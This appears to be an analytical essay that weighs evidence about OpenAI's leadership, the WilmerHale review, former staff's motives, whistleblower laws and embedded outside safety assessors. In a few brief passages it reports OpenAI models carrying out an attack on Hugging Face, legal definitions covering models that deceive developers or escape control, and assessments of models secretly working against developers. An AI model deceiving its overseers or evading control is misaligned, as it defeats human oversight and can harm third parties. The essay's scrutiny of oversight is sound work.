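WilmerHale's finding on safety is about why the directors dismissed the chief executive, and it could be correct whether OpenAI tested its models well or badly. Directors might dismiss a chief executive for misleading them even if the company tests carefully. The summary has no evidence on whether employees could have stolen GPT-4 or how much computing power the Superalignment team received. It also could not have covered the rushed tests of GPT-4o, which took place after the review ended.

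A forum post from early 2024, *An OA update*, passed on a claim that the lawyers looked only at the firing and did not offer witnesses confidentiality. The claim about scope seems too strong, because the summary mentions management and governance issues beyond those the old board had known about. Nobody has confirmed the claim about confidentiality, but it would matter more if true, because Altman had been back in charge since November and an employee who criticised him to lawyers working for his company would have wanted to know whether he would hear about it.

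Companies usually choose their own investigators, and a large law firm has a reputation to protect. The committee's position is a bigger reason for caution, because Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Fortune (2023) described the new board as more favourable to him. If Taylor and Summers had found that the old directors were right, they would have restarted the crisis they had joined to end.

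Outsiders cannot check the inquiry's work because OpenAI published only the summary. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that the summary does not explain what had destroyed the trust. Tech Brew, summarising The New Yorker's investigation, wrote that the inquiry did not produce a written report. If that is right, the public has only the committee's account of what the lawyers concluded, and the committee decided what to include.

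Two of the published findings are also narrower than they sound. WilmerHale found that the old board's statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, "accurately recounted" the board's reasons for removing him. The directors had given their real reasons, but the finding doesn't establish whether they were right about him. WilmerHale found too that his conduct did not mandate removal. A chief executive could mislead his directors more than once without forcing them to dismiss him, so this finding doesn't show whether the lawyers thought Altman had lied.

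Some of the missing detail came out later through Musk's lawsuit. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over records of the firing. The depositions from that case are a much better guide to the loss of trust than the summary, because they name incidents and include screenshots.

### The reply from Taylor and Summers

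In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. They used OpenAI as their example and accused Altman of undermining the board's oversight and encouraging a "toxic culture of lying". The Decoder reported that Taylor and Summers rejected these claims in a reply to the magazine. Taylor and Summers cited the WilmerHale review and wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

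This first-hand testimony from two directors deserves weight for the months it covers, but it doesn't contradict Toner and McCauley, whose complaints concern earlier events. Altman may also have been more careful with his directors after one board had fired him. Directors find out what an executive has kept from them only if someone else tells them. McCauley too might have called Altman forthcoming before she learned, by chance, about Microsoft's test in India.

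Taylor and Summers also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. Their own summary does not go that far. It gives the old board's reasons for acting, but the lawyers may never have considered whether there were other good reasons.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises OpenAI, doubted that the reply was written in good faith. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he also answered a post on X that attacked Toner's motives. He pointed out that the old directors had agreed to give up their seats and reinstate Altman once nearly all the employees threatened to leave. If the directors had wanted to destroy the company, he argued, they could have kept their seats and let it collapse.

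Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, after his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein became public (Fortune, 2025). He could now tell outsiders what WilmerHale told the committee, if his confidentiality duties allow it.

### Why more than 700 employees signed

Far more insiders have signed a letter supporting Altman than have signed any criticism of him. On 20 November 2023, three days after the board fired him, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that he return and that every director resign. They wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", and that they might follow Altman to Microsoft.

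Money was one reason to sign the letter. Even an employee who thought Altman was a liar could have lost a lot of money by saying so that week. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but it had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. A second sale was due in early 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, and some investors were considering valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

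Signing the staff letter carried little risk, since Microsoft had promised everyone a job. Refusing was risky, because Altman might come back and see whose names were missing. Staff spent the weekend pressing Sutskever to change sides, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Aschenbrenner, who did not sign, later said that employees had been pressured to sign. According to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the directors should go but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them.

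Under those conditions, a high signing rate is weak evidence that the staff trusted Altman, as an invented example shows. Suppose 95 percent of the employees who trusted him signed, and so did 80 percent of those who did not, out of fear for the company, their shares or their jobs. If 91 percent signed overall, which is about the letter's actual rate, then 27 percent of the staff, or about 200 people, would not have trusted him.

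There is some direct evidence that doubters signed. Sutskever, Murati and Campbell all signed the letter to save the company and later gave evidence for Musk's side.

Support also seems to have been uneven. When about 90 percent of the company had signed, only five of the nine remaining employees who had co-written an OpenAI paper on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) had done so. The outsiders who noticed this might have found nothing unusual if they had picked a different paper, so it is only a hint that some safety researchers had reservations.

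The letter is better evidence about the board than about Altman. The directors had dismissed a popular chief executive without giving his staff a proper reason, and employees could object to that whatever they thought of his honesty. Still, the signatures are evidence against the most extreme charges. If many employees had thought Altman was about to release something catastrophic, more of them would probably have accepted a financial loss to remove him.

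### Defenders and mixed verdicts

Joshua Achiam, the safety researcher who later testified for OpenAI, defended Altman's safety record on X two days after the reinstatement was announced. Achiam (2023) called it "far from perfect" but "way better than most alternatives". He began by disclosing his financial interest in the company, and promised to rely mostly on things outsiders could see.

His history makes his defence of Altman more persuasive. In 2019 he firmly opposed turning OpenAI's research into products because he feared that commercial incentives would harm safety, so he had taken the critics' main worry seriously for years before he defended Altman. But his interests had also become more closely tied to the company's, and by the time of the trial he was its chief futurist, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

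Achiam and Leike may not disagree about the facts, since a company can be better than its competitors and still break its promises. Achiam compared Altman with the people who might otherwise be running a leading AI company, while Leike compared OpenAI with what it had promised his team.

Other former staff gave mixed assessments. Brundage thought that no leading laboratory was ready for AGI, but still encouraged people to work at OpenAI. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left in late 2024, also addressed his first public warning to the whole industry, writing in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no laboratory had solved alignment.

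Both men were well placed to notice if OpenAI was much more careless than its competitors, but neither led with that accusation. Their statements suggest that competition explains much of what the harsher critics blame on Altman, though they are not a defence of his record. Adler later joined the twelve former employees who offered the court a brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring.

The people who still work at OpenAI are not a representative sample either. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. The estimate came from Kokotajlo, who had left in April and must have learned of the later departures from others.

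Suppose that 15 researchers on a team of 30 are critical of the company and 15 are content. If 12 of the critics and two of the others leave, 86 percent of the departed will be critical (12 of 14), compared with 19 percent of those who stay (3 of 16). A reporter who calls former staff and a lawyer who calls current staff will each hear mostly one view, and both will be badly wrong about how the original team was divided.

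### The motives of each witness

Critics of OpenAI might want revenge for losing their jobs or being on the losing side of a dispute there, or might want to win its customers for a competitor they work for. Each of the nine main witnesses has at least one interest of this kind, but nearly all have also said or done something that a purely self-interested person would have avoided.

| Witness | Reasons for caution | Reasons for trust |
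|---|---|---|
| Toner | Lost her seat after voting to fire Altman; had praised Anthropic | Told the Senate that Altman had described OpenAI's testing fairly |
| McCauley | Left with Toner after the same defeat | Used milder words than the lawyer who questioned her |
| Sutskever | Runs a competing company; had wanted Altman gone for a year | Owns a large stake in OpenAI; admitted how much he knew only second-hand |
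| Murati | Runs a competing company | Wanted Altman reinstated; called her complaint one about management |
| Leike | Lost a dispute over computing power; moved to Anthropic | Spoke before OpenAI dropped its threat to critics' equity |
| Saunders | Campaigns for AI regulation | Testified under oath, with no known job at a competitor |
| Kokotajlo | Runs a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI; expects catastrophe | Was ready to lose most of his savings |
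| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI dismissed him | Wrote his memo on security while still employed |
| Campbell | Her team closed | Conceded that OpenAI was probably safer than Musk's company |

Resentment is the easiest motive to test, because we can check whether the criticism came before the grievance. Aschenbrenner complained about security before he lost his job, and Sutskever wrote his memo before he lost his board seat. *An OA update* summarises press reports that Murati put her criticisms in a memo to Altman himself before the board fired him. Someone plotting against him would have had little reason to warn him. When the board then made her interim chief executive, she planned to bring him back, which would have cost her the top job.

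Toner's and McCauley's motives are harder to judge, since they made their public accusations after they had lost their board seats. But WilmerHale later reviewed the firing, and Taylor told reporters that the review had found that the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODAloop (2024). Because this was a concession by the new chairman to the people he had replaced, it makes spite an unlikely reason for the firing, though it doesn't rule out some bitterness in what the two women said afterwards.

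A witness who works for a competitor has a continuing reason to criticise. Leike joined Anthropic later in the month he resigned, and Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer, so his complaint about OpenAI's safety culture helped his new employer. He may already have been talking to Anthropic when he posted. But he posted six days before OpenAI told former staff that their equity was safe, so he took a financial risk he could have avoided by waiting.

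Sutskever has reasons both to damage OpenAI and to protect it. He estimated on the stand that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, Frances Wang reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That stake probably outweighs any advantage his own company would gain from embarrassing Altman. He also testified that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, which hurt Musk's side, whose lawyers were relying on Sutskever's criticism of Altman.

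Several witnesses have built careers on the dangers of AI. Kokotajlo's forecasts attract more readers if people are worried, and Saunders wanted Congress to pass a law. Their motive to exaggerate is weaker than it looks, because most chose the subject when it paid badly and few people cared. The greater risk is that they sincerely mistake an ordinary compromise for neglect.

Toner, McCauley and Kokotajlo have all had links to effective altruism, so a shared outlook might explain why they agree. One way to test this is to look for the same claims from people outside the group. Murati is not known as an effective altruist, and she supplied the best evidence that Altman had misreported legal advice. Zilis, whose loyalties lay with Musk, agreed with Toner that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before its launch. But nobody outside the circle of safety researchers has given comparable support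 to the charge that OpenAI was reckless.

### The same test for the company's side

OpenAI's defenders have at least as much money at stake. In a letter to Altman about possible conflicts of interest, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a report that a co-founder's share of the company was worth nearly $30 billion. The co-founder was Brockman, who testified for the defence. The House committee also complained that OpenAI had set up an audit committee to review its leaders' conflicts but had given no details of its work.

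Altman's interests are less direct. Axios reported that at the trial, Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. These stakes give him reasons unrelated to OpenAI's mission to want it to grow quickly. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", but this adds almost nothing to the evidence, because a dishonest chief executive would say the same.

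The company's side also made admissions against its interest, and these deserve the same credit as Toner's concessions. Kwon confirmed how long the threat to employees' equity had existed. The testing team's representative admitted that the schedule for GPT-4o had been compressed. Microsoft withdrew its denial of the test in India. None of them gained anything obvious by this, except perhaps avoiding worse embarrassment later.

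### Where motive matters most

A witness's motive matters less when there is other evidence. In the earlier invented case of the skipped safety review, a grudge cut the witness's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2. If there is also a document with a ratio of 20, the grudge is almost irrelevant.

| Evidence that the company skipped the review | No grudge | Grudge |
|---|---|---|
| The witness alone | 63% | 46% |
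| The witness and a document | 97% | 94% |

The witnesses' motives have little effect on the claims about exit contracts and the India test, because those claims rest on signatures and admissions. Even a reader who assumes that Kokotajlo hated OpenAI would have to accept that Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval.

A witness's motives matter more when the testimony concerns a private conversation, such as the one in which Altman allegedly denied to Amodei that a clause existed. Amodei runs OpenAI's closest competitor, so readers have to make a large allowance for his self-interest. Saunders's claim about access controls also lacks a public record, but he had less to gain from it. The possibility that he misunderstood the flaw is a better reason to doubt the claim than any grudge.

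A witness's motives matter most when the witness is judging what other people wanted. Three directors agree on the fact that Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT. Toner inferred that he kept it from them to escape oversight, and she drew that inference after a long struggle with him. Leike's remark about shiny products and Kokotajlo's charge of recklessness are judgements of the same kind. So is Taylor and Summers's praise of Altman as forthcoming, since they had staked their reputations on keeping him.

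A witness's motives also affect which events they choose to mention. A critic with a grudge can describe six real incidents accurately and leave out sixty in which Altman told the board everything it needed to know. Checking the six would not reveal the omission. Bias can therefore distort a claim about a pattern more easily than an account of a single incident, and testing such a claim also requires board papers, review logs and emails from weeks that gave no cause for complaint.

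## Checks that do not rely on former employees

OpenAI's files could settle most of the disputes its former insiders started. In 2024, outsiders could see those files only if someone leaked them or a court ordered the company to hand them over. Current staff, regulators and outside researchers now have other ways to get at them, although most of what they find goes to officials or a board committee before it reaches the public.

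### California's law for current staff

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but not when they go to a reporter.

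A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

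The other ground is that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. This suits complaints like those of 2024 better, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If OpenAI skips a review it promised in that framework, it now breaks the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

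But OpenAI writes the framework. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the Californian law and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework, because it mostly covers models released outside the company and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from third parties. The group is critical of OpenAI, but anyone can compare the two documents. OpenAI could still skip a step that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without breaking this part of the law. It could also skip the joint review with Microsoft if it left that out of the new framework.

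Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief, a lower bar than reasonable cause. The company must send her monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any she accuses. McCauley reportedly learned of Microsoft's test in India by chance. Under a rule like this, an employee's report of a similar breach should reach the directors within about three months, if the law covers that kind of breach.

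SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports. It would have made OpenAI's old exit contracts less effective at keeping information from the attorney general, but it still allows some promises not to criticise a company in public.

Under SB 53, an employee punished after reporting a concern must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps employees because employers' motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male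 employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof would favour someone in her position, but most concerns about child safety fall far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

The law's limits also matter for the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face hack. *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (AFP, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied dismissing them for their warnings. SB 53 could protect a covered employee who took a serious concern about such an investigation to the attorney general, but it gives no similar protection for sharing that concern with an outside safety group.

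No whistleblower report about OpenAI under SB 53 is publicly known. That is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The attorney general may share them with lawmakers and other agencies, and must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. Those totals will probably not reveal which company a report concerned. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) nonetheless calls the secure channel a step forward.

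### The federal bill, Europe and OpenAI's own policy

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill proposed in the U.S. Senate, would fit Saunders's complaint much better. It defines an "AI security vulnerability" as any lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI by theft or other means. Under it, an engineer could report a way around OpenAI's access controls without showing that anyone had used it or that a catastrophe was likely.

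| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Weak security | Covered if it breaks the law's rules or creates a catastrophic danger | Covered if it could allow the theft of state-of-the-art AI |
| Who can receive a report | The attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and certain people inside the company |
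| What a successful employee can get | Court orders and legal fees, besides remedies under other laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. Like California's law, the bill would not protect disclosures to the press.

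Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Its sponsors included Josh Hawley, who had questioned Toner at the 2024 hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups supported it. But as of its June 2026 update, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

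In October 2026, Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a narrower House bill, which would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces that the Federal Trade Commission oversees. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so such a law might help an employee who knows that a company's public safety claims are false.

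In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool that lets people report breaches of the EU's AI Act to its AI Office, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered reports of such breaches. The directive protects former workers and contractors, and allows them to go public in some cases, for example if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has acted in time. It comes closer to the fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter than either American text does. It is less clear how far the directive would help an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco. The AI Office decides what to investigate and can act only on breaches of the AI Act. The Act does not, for example, require a company to give a particular research team a fifth of its computing power.

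OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Staff can report concerns to managers, the legal team or an anonymous hotline, and the company promises not to retaliate and recognises their right to approach government agencies. A report can cover almost anything, including a shortage of computing power. But the company investigates itself and decides whether to publish the result, so the policy is more useful for fixing a problem than for proving to outsiders that it existed. A dated report to the hotline could still become good evidence later.

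### Reports that companies must file

Some duties under SB 53 apply whether or not an employee complains. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk tests and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o almost three months after launch. The same delay would be illegal for a new model that the law covers, unless the company had already published the required summary elsewhere. But the summary need not state how many days the testers had, so it could omit the information needed to check the complaint about GPT-4o.

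The company may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so investigators can ask for it. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

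Some outsiders have already claimed that OpenAI's release of its model GPT-5.3-Codex violated California's rules, according to Not For Private Gain. Critics can make such claims by comparing a published promise with a published report, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The rule would not have revealed the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, because the hacker took design details rather than weights.

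It is less clear whether SB 53 covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills at the time, so lawyers could dispute whether the attack qualified. Hugging Face itself made the attack public. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to the police.

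OpenAI voluntarily discloses some incidents. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, includes six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by OpenAI's models over the previous six months. These reports can help outsiders check claims about what the models do, but they are not designed to reveal whether an executive misled the board.

### Attorneys general and Congress

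The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also hold OpenAI to the 20 concessions they secured before allowing it to restructure. The company must publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain expected the first one soon. The group wanted it to reveal when the foundation's Safety and Security Committee had delayed a model and how the company had told the committee about incidents. But OpenAI writes the report and can keep it vague unless the attorneys general press for detail.

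There is already some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who leads it, testified at Musk's trial that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, that its questions had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works, but he was under oath and OpenAI's release records could contradict him. His testimony is evidence that safety reviews at OpenAI have sometimes caused delays since he took over the committee. It has no bearing on the joint board with Microsoft in 2022.

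California's attorney general also supervises charities and can demand records from them. The office could ask whether the nonprofit's directors received accurate information, which is closer to the former directors' complaint than anything in SB 53. It can keep its findings confidential during an investigation and may settle without publishing the documents.

Congress has fewer reasons to keep quiet. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Democrats take the majority in January 2027, and WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's firing, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Senators sent OpenAI a letter with detailed questions in 2024, but the company could choose how fully to answer it. A subpoena is a legal order for documents or testimony, and a private confidentiality agreement is generally no excuse for ignoring one.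 A committee could use a subpoena to get the answer that Toner felt unable to give Hawley in 2024.

Of these channels, a congressional subpoena has the widest reach. It can cover events from before SB 53 existed, and it can go to Microsoft as well as OpenAI. The committee also decides what to publish, which is an advantage but also a weakness, because politicians can release the most embarrassing email and leave out the reply that explains it. A committee also gets only what it asks for. At the 2024 hearing, nobody asked Saunders when the security gaps had existed. A subpoena as vague as those questions would produce many documents but might not reveal the dates.

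### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work with some of the company's internal material.

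| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted contact with staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no published results on models used only inside the company |
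| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

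OpenAI has several ways to limit what the assessors publish. It sees Transluce's report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if this affected its conclusions, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee gets the full version. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for an exploitable security flaw, but a warning would be much less useful if the delay lasted until after a product launch.

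These terms are better than some earlier ones. METR wrote that in a previous evaluation, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, although the company's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's new right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

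The assessors' contact with employees matters most for checking claims like those of the former insiders. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report her manager is unlikely to use that route. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack screenshots were some of the best evidence in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

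Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. A refusal would not be a sign of guilt, though readers might take it as one. Suppose OpenAI would always refuse to confirm a false statement and would refuse to confirm a true but embarrassing one half the time. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and someone who had given the employee's claim a 30 percent chance of being true should lower that to 18 percent. A confirmation would be much stronger evidence, because the company would be admitting the claim.

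By comparison, Anthropic had pledged to give independent embedded evaluators employee-level access, and Altman made his own promise in response, according to Mowshowitz.

OpenAI's assessors are well placed to check whether its tests catch dangerous behaviour, which a former employee may know about from only one project. None of the four agreements is about staff access to model weights, the computing power each team gets or what executives tell the board. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

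### Four claims and the records that would settle them

The table applies these channels to four complaints from 2022 to 2024. A record is "out of reach" if no channel now in use has made it public and no law requires OpenAI to publish it.

| Claim | Record that would settle it | Channel that could reach it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of employees could have got past the access controls and stolen GPT-4 | The security team's dated reports of the flaw, and tests of ordinary accounts | A congressional subpoena | Out of reach |
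| OpenAI released or changed a model without the joint board's review | The joint board's log of submissions and approvals | A subpoena to OpenAI or Microsoft; for new models, the attorney general if the published framework requires the review | Microsoft has admitted the India case, but the full log is out of reach |
| The Superalignment team got far less computing power than OpenAI had promised | The total secured by July 2023 and the team's usage records | A congressional subpoena, or possibly an inquiry by an attorney general | Out of reach |
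| Altman misled his executives and directors | His messages, the replies, and board papers from the same weeks | A lawsuit, a subpoena or an inquiry into the nonprofit's oversight | Partly public through Musk's lawsuit |

An engineer who found a similar flaw in the access controls today would have more options than Saunders had. SB 53 requires OpenAI's framework to describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from insiders as well as outsiders, so she could report OpenAI if it didn't follow the framework. But the attorney general would examine the current system, not the one Saunders described.

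The joint board's log should be the easiest of these records to obtain, because both OpenAI and Microsoft may hold copies. An investigator could ask Microsoft for its copy without telling OpenAI which entries were of interest, then compare it with OpenAI's. Only OpenAI has the figures on computing power, and nobody who could demand them has an obvious reason to do so. A shortage on one research team is not a safety incident, and the assessors' agreements do not cover it. A committee could subpoena the figures, but it would have to decide that a broken promise about research justified doing so.

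Messages can show that Altman told two people different things, but they may not show whether he knew one version was false. A note to a colleague explaining what he intended would help, if he ever wrote one. Other records have to be found before they are deleted, because companies routinely delete old logs and emails. SB 53 requires developers to keep information for five years only if they redacted it from their published safety documents, so the law would not preserve an access log from 2023.
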